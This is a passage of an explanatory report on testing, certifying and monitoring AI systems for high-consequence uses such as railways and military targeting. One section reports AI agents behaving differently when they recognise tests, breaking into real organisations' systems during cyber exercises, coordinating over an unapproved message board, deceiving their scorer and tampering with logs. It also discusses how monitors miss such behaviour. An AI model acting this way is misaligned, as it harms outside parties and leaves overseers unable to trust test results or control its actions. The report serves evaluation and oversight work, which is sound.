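Tests on hard tasks don't show whether models have become dependable on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam above them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The strictest score estimates, from six runs per question, the probability that a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each.

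The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86 percent on the strict score. The table compares the strict score with the score expected if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong.

| Model | Single try | 16 of 16, expected if errors were independent | 16 of 16, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
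| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

The measured scores are much higher than the independent ones because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Almost all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were on questions it got wrong every time, so it resembles the second of the two agents above.

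It is difficult, however, to recognise in advance which questions models will fail. Failing one variant of a question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three variants produced 11 failures in 324 attempts. Testers who had tried only those three would have had little warning of the fourth. This family also suggests that a second model may not be a reliable backup, because models from different companies may fail on the same input.

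These percentages do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, which lowers models' scores, and required at least three of four people to answer each family's original question correctly, which raises people's scores. Even so, individual people got only 90.8 percent of these questions right, so the exam does not show that a person would be more reliable than the best models. Some failures were refusals to answer, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strict score by about four points.

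Grading errors also limit what such an exam can establish. A language model marked the answers, and an audit by another model found that about 3 percent of those marked wrong were arguably right. These were 0.3 percent of all answers, a small share for an exam but 30 times the 1-in-10,000 limit in the rail company's claim. The audit did not cover answers marked right, where a grading error would hide a failure.

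### When a model recognises the test

Every method described so far assumes that the system will behave in use as it did in the test. A detector can tell a staged encounter from a real one only by differences in the images. A language model can recognize that a company's name is fictional or that a task resembles a known benchmark, and it may then behave differently.

Suppose the repair agent breaks a safety rule in 1 percent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it completed 299 test runs without a violation, the zero-failure bound would put its violation rate at no more than 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If the agent never recognised tests, it would have only a 5 percent chance of passing all 299 runs. If it recognises nine tests in ten, its violation rate during testing falls to 0.1 percent and its chance of passing rises to 74 percent. More runs of the same kind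 would give a more precise estimate of the violation rate during testing, but not of the rate in real tasks.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and concludes that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

A test can also make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid if it thought real people could be hurt. But if the model mistakes reality for a simulation, any harm it causes is real. In 2026 this happened during testing.

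### Tests that caused harm in 2026

In September, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises from the same outside supplier. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one case, a model mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional target, copied its users' data and deleted records.

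Anthropic at first attributed the attacks mainly to models that sincerely believed they were in a simulation, but later withdrew that explanation. The model in the most serious incident repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers restarted it from points in the transcript and strengthened that evidence, it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns from the same transcript, so testers who saw only the original run would have judged it far too favourably.

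Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misconduct this severe. They had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated. Anthropic has since built one. In it, the model from the most serious incident took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The 30 percent figure may therefore reflect better judgement, or it may overstate how often they would do so in a real system. Anthropic is therefore cautious about both results.

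In July, agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two exercises, according to the AISI technical paper quoted by Willison (2026). The agents' attacks on outsiders failed, and AISI knows of no harm. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI were involved, and that some created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. In October, AISI published an analysis of why one of the models had pursued an attack that nobody had authorised. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the cause was not a faulty configuration.

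The largest incident took place at OpenAI, also in July. Three investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they describe agents that used an unapproved shared message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents were involved, each in a supposedly separate test environment (Greenblatt, 2026). They also worked together for days to deceive the program that scored them, and tried to tamper with logs.

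### Isolation and realism

Testers have to block a model's internet connection with controls the model cannot change, because telling it that it has no access does not isolate it. They also have to try to get out themselves before the first run, and stop the test automatically if any unexpected traffic appears. Where an exercise needs real access, as AISI's did, they can restrict it to a short list of approved addresses and use a monitor that can interrupt the agent. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from its incidents. A separate monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the worst case, because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors should therefore check an agent's actions as well as its reasoning.

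Agents also need isolation from one another and from the scoring program, or the results lose their statistical meaning. If one agent's discovery reaches 1,200 others, their runs are no longer independent and may provide little more evidence than a single trial. Logs belong on a machine that the agents cannot alter. Even with good logs, testers can overlook an incident. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of its four incidents, and the company later searched 481 million transcripts.

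Strict isolation makes a test safer but also easier to recognise. An agent that finds an empty internet and a company with no customers has good evidence that it is being tested. Testers can reduce this problem by filling the simulated world with realistic records and by varying how real its details look while keeping the task the same. If the repair agent behaves differently when the crew's names look invented, its test results are weak evidence of how it would behave with a real crew. Unchanged behaviour is reassuring only about the details the testers varied, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

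Realism also depends on which version of the system is tested. Cybersecurity evaluators usually switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do, and all the incidents at Anthropic and AISI happened under those conditions. The rail company also needs to test the complete product, with the safeguards, tools, permissions and instructions it will have in service. The instructions should state which systems the agent may touch, and none of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents did so.

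The company could get the most realistic inputs by testing the agent silently on live fault reports while human dispatchers stay in charge. This would show how often the agent's first decision is unsafe, and the agent would have little reason to suspect a test. But once the agent decides to close a line that the dispatcher keeps open, the real railway no longer matches the one its decision would have produced. The company can then test the agent's later decisions only in a simulation, or on a small part of the railway where a person approves each action before it takes effect.

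## Deciding whether to release the system

Test results rarely amount to a plain pass or fail. Suppose the rail company has staged 30,000 encounters between a train and a dummy on the track, and its detector has missed none. The zero-failure bound then gives these upper limits on the miss rate, at 95 percent confidence:

| Dummy | Encounters without a miss | Miss rate could be as high as | Limit of 1 in 10,000 |
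|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Shown |
| Adult | 24,000 | 1 in 8,000 | Undecided |
| In the dark | 12,000 | 1 in 4,000 | Undecided |
| Child | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | Undecided |
| Lying down | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Undecided |

The detector has never missed a dummy, but the company cannot approve driverless trains because, under its claim, an undecided subgroup counts as a failure. The company can stage more encounters, add a safeguard, drop the project or look for a less demanding use, such as warning a driver who stays in charge. That use needs its own claim, because a detector that makes drivers less watchful could do harm even if it rarely misses anyone.

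### A short assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument, with its evidence and its doubts, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates of such cases for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, covering autonomous systems with learned components. They distinguish claims about the system, factual evidence, and the arguments that link the two. For the warning system, the rail company might write:

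- **Claim:** With the detector switched on, drivers start braking for people on the track at least as early as they do now, both by day and in the dark.
- **Argument:** Drivers can still brake without a warning. If the detector misses someone, they are no worse off than today, provided they keep watching the track.
- **Evidence:** The detector missed none of 30,000 dummies, and none of 1,000 real people during two years of silent running. In a simulator trial, testers suppressed some warnings, and drivers used to the detector reacted as quickly as drivers who had never had one.
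- **Known doubts:** Dummies may be easier to detect than people. A simulator cannot reproduce years of routine. Nobody has tested the detector in snow, and the supplier has withheld its training images.

Bloomfield and colleagues build arguments from five kinds of step, which makes weak steps easier to find. The company decomposes the claim when it treats day and night separately. It substitutes when it uses dummies in place of people. It makes a vague term concrete when it replaces "early" with "at least 270 metres away". It calculates when it derives a bound from clean encounters, and it incorporates evidence when it cites the test log.

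Each step needs a justification, called a side claim. The side claim for the dummies is that the detector finds real people at least as easily as it finds dummies. The 1,000 real encounters support this only weakly, because they establish only that the detector misses at most about 1 in 330 real people.

The templates also include a place for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the case. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as recordings in which drivers brake later with the detector than without it. An undercutting defeater is a reason for doubt that doesn't show the claim is false. For example, the company might learn that the drivers in the simulator trial had guessed its purpose. The company would then have to answer the defeater with new evidence or weaken the claim.

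### The doubts that remain

Because the Sandia procedure requires assessors to report what they could not assess, the withheld training images belong in the case, although no test failed because of them. The company lists them with its other doubts and decides how to treat each one:

| Uncertainty | What the company knows | Treatment | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses in the staged conditions | At most 1 in 10,000 overall, and 1 in 1,000 for people lying down | Bounded | Head of testing |
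| Real people may be harder to detect than dummies | No misses in 1,000 real encounters | Reduced | Head of testing |
| Drivers may watch the track less | No effect in the simulator trial | Reduced | Head of driver training |
| Snow | No tests | Guarded against: staff switch the detector off, and drivers follow the old rules | Control room manager |
| A hidden trigger in the training data | Not assessed, because the supplier withheld the images | Accepted for 12 months | Safety director |
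| Software updates | Any update could change any result | Guarded against: no update without new approval | Chief engineer |

A real table would name a person in each row, because nobody can ask a department why it accepted a risk. That person also needs the authority to act, including to stop the trains. Acceptance is the easiest treatment to abuse because it takes only a signature, so it should come with a written reason and an expiry date. The safety director can defend accepting the risk of a hidden trigger here because a watchful driver may still see the person, but accepting it for driverless trains would be much harder to defend.

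Smith and colleagues provide a rubric that grades a model's data, evaluation, deployment and trustworthiness as high, medium or low risk. It grades withheld data as high risk, whatever the model's test scores. The rubric is lenient elsewhere, since a model can count as medium risk even if its evaluation criteria are "ill defined or misaligned with the mission". A system should not be released for a high-consequence use if its test measured the wrong thing.

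No table can list every possible event. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that under the definition used by ISO, the international standards body, a risk concerns a known event whose probability or consequences are uncertain. With an "unknown unknown", even the nature of the event is uncertain, so nobody can list it in a table. The company can still guard against some of these events by keeping the driver, who can brake for something no engineer thought of.

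### Can anyone trust the argument?

The people who write an assurance case usually want to release the system, so they tend to collect evidence in its favour and overlook the rest. This confirmation bias can lead to deaths. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the dangers that led to the fire. Many of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for 30 years.

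Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the sources of doubt. One of their remedies is a counter-case, which tries to refute the claim. The rail company could have a second team argue that the detector makes drivers slower to brake. That team should not report to the managers who want the release, because it would then probably share their bias.

Critics also object that nobody can calculate how much confidence a whole case deserves. Suppose the case depends on five sub-claims, each 95 percent likely to be true. If the sub-claims are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77 percent. If at most one can be false at a time, the probability is 75 percent, and if they can only be false together, it is 95 percent. The assessor seldom knows which of these applies, and the 95 percent for a sub-claim such as "the simulator is realistic" is also a guess.

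Bloomfield and colleagues concede that calculating confidence is "very much a research topic". In many cases, they expect assessors to work on each defeater until they judge it no longer matters. Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods in 2017 and showed that they can produce implausible results.

An overall confidence figure would therefore add little to the rail company's case. The bounds in individual rows are more useful, because an outsider can check them against the test log. A written case gives outsiders a specific argument to challenge, but a case that only its authors have read is weak evidence that the system is safe.

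### What approval requires in four fields

A company can accept risks to its own money, but the people on the track have not agreed to be put at risk. This is one reason why many high-consequence fields require approval or review from outside the development team. In the US military, the operational test office does part of this review. It is legally responsible for approving test plans for all major weapons programmes, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The table compares this with three other regimes.

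| Field | Who approves | What they must be shown | Rules for learned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons | The military departments decide on fielding; the operational test office approves test plans for major programmes | Effectiveness and suitability in realistic conditions, before full-rate production | A Pentagon manual from December 2024, which excludes generative AI |
| US medical devices | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | For most AI devices, substantial equivalence to a device already on the market; for the riskiest devices, reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Non-binding guidance, including a final document on planned changes (December 2024) and a draft on the whole life cycle (January 2025) |
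| Civil aviation | European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA | Compliance with airworthiness rules, including failure limits that depend on severity | EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025; the FAA published a road map in 2024 |
| High-risk uses under the EU AI Act | Usually the provider itself; an outside body for some products and biometric systems | Risk management, suitable data, documentation, logs, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy, robustness and security | The Act itself, in force since August 2024 |

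Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because the supporting technical standards were late. The Act excludes military systems and largely leaves aircraft and railways to separate laws for those sectors, so the train detector would mainly have to satisfy railway rules.

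None of the four regimes sets a general maximum failure rate for a learned model. Aviation comes closest, but its limits apply to failures of aircraft systems, and engineers still have to work out what those limits imply for a model inside such a system. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. In practice, the applicant proposes a limit and has to defend it, so the precise claim at the top of the assurance case matters even where the law does not require one.

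Writing better rules is difficult. *SoK* (2026) examines Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Evaluators test each claim on a list, such as which encryption key sizes a product supports. A learned classifier has no such list, and no specification describes its typical failures, so people have to discover them. It is still unclear what a requirement for a classifier should say or how an evaluator would check it.

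Programme offices may not find the rules they need, even where those rules exist. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) traces an imaginary AI project through the planning steps of the Pentagon's main route for buying software. The rules supported rapid delivery and general cybersecurity well, but instructions on training data, when to retrain and declining performance were weak, missing or scattered across supplementary documents. Each programme office therefore has to interpret them for itself.

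### Who is left to check?

An approval rule works only if independent people have time to apply it. In May 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to drop functions that no law required and cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. At the time, 106 of the 126 posts were filled (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). Hegseth called the functions redundant and expected to save $300 million a year. By September 2025, the number of posts had risen to 45 (Military Times, 2026).

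GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff had to take on more programmes, some outside their expertise, and warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Congress had asked the office to report on how the reorganisation affected testing, but by May 2026 it had missed the deadline.

The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes left it for ordinary reasons, such as finishing their tests or being cancelled. Even so, the number of programmes per post rose from about 2.1 with the original 126 posts to about 3.8 with 45. These ratios are rough because the posts include administrators and exclude contractors, whose support Hegseth also ended.

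Coverage is thinnest on the "middle tier" pathway, which lets programmes skip traditional steps so they can field weapons sooner. In February 2026, the office's list included 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier programmes. The cuts may not be the main cause, since the office's formal mandate does not cover the pathway, and it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand its oversight there. Staff feared that the armed services could use the pathway to avoid legally required tests.

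GAO identified a risk that hidden faults could reach troops, but no confirmed case. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak reassurance, because the test office, which would document such faults, has lost so many people. The office maintains in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it has kept its objectivity and independence. GAO's findings don't contradict that, but an independent office can still lack the staff to examine a weapon properly.

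For *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, GAO surveyed ten defence organisations about one AI use each. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and four had not identified its operational risks. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts, and that officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during its restructuring.

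Ten cases cannot represent the 378 AI uses the department had counted by February 2026. The survey took place in summer 2025, so the weaknesses it found existed before the department's push for speed in 2026. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the division's staffing needs.

### The dispute over speed

In January 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that lists testing and certification among possible "blockers". The strategy created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. It also required the department's AI office to make arrangements with suppliers so that the military could deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release.

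The board can waive many of the rules written for learned models, because most of the detailed safeguards for AI, such as the independent test set, come from departmental policy rather than statute. It cannot waive the test office's legal duty to approve test plans for major programmes.

The department argues that military AI is a race and that models improve too quickly for forces to rely on ones that are months or years old. The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth described barriers, including those in testing, as operational risks. Soldiers are also in danger when they have to fight without a useful system, and test reports do not include the resulting losses.

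Weapons programmes are slow. In June 2025, GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability. GAO argues that the plans were often unrealistic from the start and that testing reveals this late in the programme, though programmes often blame the problems found in testing.

Both GAO and the test office therefore favour integrated testing, in which developmental and operational testers plan together and share data. For example, pilots might fly an early version while engineers can still change it cheaply, and the data would reduce the testing needed at the end. The test office wants to greatly reduce, or even eliminate, the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. With a learned model, testers can share plans, tools and most results with the developers, but they still have to withhold the independent test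 set.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), who criticize the strategy, write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that many barriers were long overdue for removal, but that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. In May 2026, it increased the number of advanced AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars but gave it no office or funding. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that hurried evaluation can backfire, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped and then stop using it.

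Their main example is the 2026 campaign against Iran. Citing press reports, they write that US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. These figures measure tempo, not accuracy or how thoroughly people checked each target. At that pace, errors could add up quickly. If one target in 100 were wrong, the first day's list of 1,000 would contain ten wrong targets.

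The Pentagon's faster route, the middle-tier pathway, does not always deliver quickly. GAO reported in its 2026 assessment of weapons programmes that the Pentagon was using this pathway more. Of eight programmes GAO examined in detail, seven still relied on immature technologies, according to MeriTalk, and some middle-tier programmes were ending without anything the military could field.

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let $q$ be the probability that a system has a serious fault. A sound system saves $B$ lives a month and a faulty one costs $H$. Testing takes $T$ months and always finds the fault, while users would need $M$ months to notice it in service. Testing first saves more lives if

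$$q\,H\,M > (1-q)\,B\,T$$

With $q = 0.2$, $H = 20$, $B = 2$ and $T = 6$, testing first is better if users would take more than 2.4 months to notice the fault. The case for releasing early is therefore strong for a program that drafts routine memos, where users see mistakes at once and can undo them, but much weaker for targeting, where a wrong strike cannot be undone and may go unnoticed for a long time.

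Integrated testing makes $T$ smaller, so it helps whichever side is right about the other numbers. The 30-day target can also allow serious testing if the tests are ready in advance. Evaluators could run a stored set of 30,000 questions on a new model in a day and have trained operators ready for a two-week trial. But preparing and renewing such tests takes more testers, and the Pentagon has cut its testing staff.

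### When the answer should be no

Even after a good test, the right decision may be not to release the system. This is the case when a failure would be irreversible, testing cannot rule out a failure rate above the tolerable limit, no safeguard makes up the difference, and waiting would do less harm than a failure might. The company should write down before the test which results would stop the release, because after years of work and spending, its managers will find reasons to call a disappointing result good enough.

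Sometimes a simpler system is the right choice. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) gives the extreme example of a programmer who uses machine learning to compute the sine function. The programmer cannot certify the result, because the model is hard to interpret, needs a reliable measure of uncertainty and may fail on inputs unlike its training data. Conventional methods can compute sine with strong mathematical guarantees. The extra uncertainty of machine learning is justified for tasks such as recognising images, where nobody can write down the rule.

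Many real choices lie between these extremes. Suppose a conventional lidar brake misses 1 person in 3,000, a rate supported by years of records. The learned detector probably misses only 1 in 50,000, but there is a probability $w$ that its true rate is as bad as the tests allow. If the tests have ruled out anything worse than 1 in 1,000, the two systems have equal expected miss rates when

$$\frac{1-w}{50{,}000} + \frac{w}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{3{,}000}$$

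which gives $w \approx 0.32$. The learned detector is the better choice unless the company thinks the bad case is at least 32 percent likely. If the tests have only ruled out rates above 1 in 100, a probability of 3 percent is enough to favour the lidar. More testing can thus justify the learned system without changing anyone's best guess about it, simply by limiting how bad it could be.

The company could also install both if it can tolerate the extra needless stops. It is still not releasing the system for driverless operation. It needs about 27,000 more encounters with people lying down, all without a failure, before that subgroup alone could meet the limit.

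## Tracking uncertainty and retesting after release

Suppose the rail company now uses its detector to warn drivers. The assurance case describes the detector's average performance over many encounters, but a driver who hears a warning needs to know how much to trust that particular warning. The average can also go out of date as the railway, the weather and the software change.

### Three sources of doubt in a single output

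Smith and colleagues separate the uncertainty in a single output by whether it comes from the model, the data or the distribution. Each source needs a different measurement.

Engineers can estimate model uncertainty by training five networks on the same images from different random starting points. If all five put the probability that a shape on the track is a person at about 0.97, the training images are probably sufficient to classify it. If their answers range from 0.2 to 0.9, more images of that kind would probably help. Engineers can estimate data uncertainty by photographing one motionless dummy 100 times in fog. The variation in the model's answers then comes mostly from noise in the images, which more training cannot remove.

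Distributional uncertainty is harder to estimate, because five networks trained without images of snow may all give the same wrong answer. Engineers can use the network's internal values to measure how far a new image lies from the training images. A large distance is a reason to distrust the other two estimates as well.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the objects it calls a person with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent should be people. Testers check this by grouping outputs by confidence and comparing each group with the correct labels. In an invented check of the train's detector, they might find:

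| Stated confidence that the object is a person | Objects | People among them | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 118 | 59% |
| 80% | 500 | 390 | 78% |
| 95% | 1,000 | 880 | 88% |
| 99% | 2,000 | 1,860 | 93% |

This detector is overconfident, mainly when its confidence scores are highest. Across all 3,700 objects, the average gap between its confidence and how often it is right is about 5.5 percentage points. The engineers can correct this by having the display show 93 percent whenever the model outputs 99.

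The correction makes the model's confidence scores match observed frequencies, but it does not make the model better at telling people from signal boxes. A model that gave every object an 88 percent confidence of being a person, the overall share of people in the table, would be perfectly calibrated but useless. The check is also weakest for the outputs that matter most. If the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a person being on an apparently empty track, testers need tens of thousands of labelled images with that output to confirm it, for the same reason that the zero-failure bound requires so many encounters.

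Language models can state their confidence in words or numbers, and they can be overconfident or underconfident. The agents that Nadgir and colleagues questioned were underconfident by 61 percentage points. Recalibration could close that gap, but it could not make the agents' ratings distinguish successes from failures. Such ratings would therefore not help a dispatcher decide which of the repair agent's plans to check.

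### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. For a guarantee of 90 percent, the engineers could proceed as follows:

1. They set aside 999 labelled images that the model has not trained on.
2. They give each image a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct label. A high score means that the model did badly.
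3. They sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new image, the system lists every label whose score would be at most 0.85, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

Suppose the model assigns a new image probabilities of 0.75 for "empty track", 0.20 for "person" and 0.05 for "animal". An ordinary classifier would report an empty track. The conformal set contains both "empty track" and "person", so the driver learns that there could be a person on the track.

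The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new image comes from the same source as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 900. In general, with $n$ images and a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, the engineers use the score at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, and

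$$P(\text{the set contains the correct label}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The method needs no assumptions about the shape of the distribution and very few about the model. For this reason, the National Academies study for the Air Force describes it as having high potential for testing. A poor model also satisfies the guarantee, but with larger sets, which are useless if they include every label.

Conformal prediction also needs many samples to limit rare failures. Suppose the company wants the set to omit "person" for at most 1 person in 10,000. It needs images from at least 9,999 independent encounters with people, and the threshold is then the worst score among them. The guarantee is an average over all the samples the engineers might have drawn. For the sample they did draw, there is a 37 percent chance that the true rate exceeds the limit. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes 29,956 encounters,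 the same number that the zero-failure test requires.

The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of input. Suppose the set contains the correct label for 92 percent of ordinary images but only 52 percent of images taken at night in the rain, which make up 5 percent of the total:

$$0.95 \times 0.92 + 0.05 \times 0.52 = 0.90$$

The method meets its guarantee, although it fails on almost half of the rainy night images. The engineers can calculate a separate threshold for each group, but this requires a separate sample for each group and works only for groups that someone thought to record.

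Distribution shift removes the guarantee, because new images no longer come from the same source as the old ones. If rainy nights rise from 5 to 30 percent of images in winter, coverage falls to 80 percent even though the model hasn't changed. As with a test set that has the wrong mix of conditions, engineers can reweight the sample if they know the new mix, but reweighting can't account for snow if the sample has no images of it.

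### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A separate program could flag images unlike the training data and pass them to a person. Researchers usually set such a program to accept 95 percent of familiar images, then measure the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) describes this share as the probability that an unfamiliar example passes as a familiar one.

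*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a difficult set of 655 unfamiliar photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. ImageNet's original annotators had put these photographs in the wrong category. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. Every combination of classifier and detection method accepted at least 51 percent of the photographs. Among eight classifiers trained on the 1,000 categories, each paired with the best of 21 detection methods, the share accepted ranged from 64.4 to 80.2 percent.

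These figures overstate how often detectors miss in general, because every picture in the set had already misled people. One strong classifier missed a share 3.8 times as high as on an earlier benchmark. Building the set also showed how hard it can be to say what counts as unfamiliar. Trained annotators examined 2,597 doubtful images using a language model and reverse image search, and could not settle on a label for 980 of them.

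*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 22 methods for detecting unfamiliar objects, using images of falling grains, nuts and other small objects taken by a prototype industrial sorting machine. The methods were not robust even in easier cases, where the unfamiliar objects were as different from the familiar ones as stones or glass are from wheat.

Choosing the method with the best average score is also risky. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared methods across 17 domains. The method with the lowest average error let through 96 percent of unfamiliar images in its worst domain. Another method had the best worst-case result but still failed badly on two other collections, so switching methods can just change where the failures occur. The rail company would have to test a detector of unfamiliar inputs on its own lines, with the foreign objects that appear there.

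The usual setting, which accepts 95 percent of familiar scenes, would raise too many false alarms on a train. If the trains pass a million clear scenes a year, the program would wrongly flag 50,000 of them. To reduce that to 100, the company would have to accept 99.99 percent of familiar scenes, but the program would then miss even more unfamiliar ones. Handing the decision to a person also takes time. A radiologist can look at a flagged scan again, but a train driver at 80 km/h may have only seconds, so the train needs an automatic response, such as those described under runtime assurance.

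Monitors for language models face similar difficulties. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested monitors on kinds of misaligned output they had not been built to detect. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, a monitoring model alone caught an average of 38.8 percent of these outputs. With two added measures of how unusual an output was, the average rose to 44.8 percent. If one output in 1,000 is misaligned, the improved monitor would catch about 45 of the 100 misaligned outputs in a batch of 100,000 and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

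### What practitioners told NIST about monitoring

Unfamiliar inputs can also become common. Data drift is a change in the inputs, for example when the company fits new headlights. Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for the same input. If the company builds a platform beside the line, a person standing two metres from the rails may no longer be in danger, even though the image looks much the same.

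Many organisations now monitor systems in use for such changes, but they have few established methods. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), NIST collected the views of over 250 participants in three workshops and reviewed 87 papers. The list below gives the paper's six categories of monitoring, each with an example for the train detector and a difficulty raised in the workshops or papers.

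| Category | Example for the train | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the detector still find people as early as it did in the tests? | Correct answers for comparison often arrive late, cost too much or do not exist |
| Operations | Are the camera and alarm working on every train? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Do drivers still watch the track? | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
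| Security | Has anyone tampered with the model? | A system may behave differently when it is being monitored |
| Compliance | Do staff switch the detector off in snow, as the approval requires? | Rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Do more people cross the line because they expect trains to stop? | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show up in any one incident |

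Some problems affect all six categories. Organisations lack trusted guidelines and standards for monitoring methods and tools, and it is often unclear what they should measure. Monitoring costs money and can expose private data. Competition rewards speed, and one participant complained of a "move fast and break things" attitude even in high-consequence domains. The participants also left basic questions open, including who should monitor a system, who must fix any problems found, and how often to check, with one asking whether "continuous" really means continuous.

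Rao and colleagues recorded opinions and did not measure how common each problem is or test any remedy. They focused on generative AI, and a railway or hospital may have better procedures than a typical software company. Still, the gaps are so basic that a buyer should not assume a supplier's monitoring works just because it exists.

### Finding out whether the system was right

To calculate a miss rate in service, the rail company needs a record, independent of the detector, of who was on the track. Staff could review a random sample of the footage, but the sample will contain very few encounters, so the company should also review every case in which the driver braked without a warning or the lidar detected something that the camera did not.

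In medicine, evidence of a model's accuracy can come too late to be useful. The interval cancers in the Swedish screening trial took up to two years to appear, and a hospital may have replaced its software by then. Successful treatment can also hide the fact that a warning was correct. If a sepsis alert leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the records may count the alert as a false alarm. Retraining the model on those records would teach it not to issue alerts in such cases.

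### What a monitor can learn before harm occurs

Counting misses is a slow way to notice that the detector has become worse. Suppose its miss rate rises tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. With 500 encounters a year, there is still a 61 percent chance that the first year passes without a miss.

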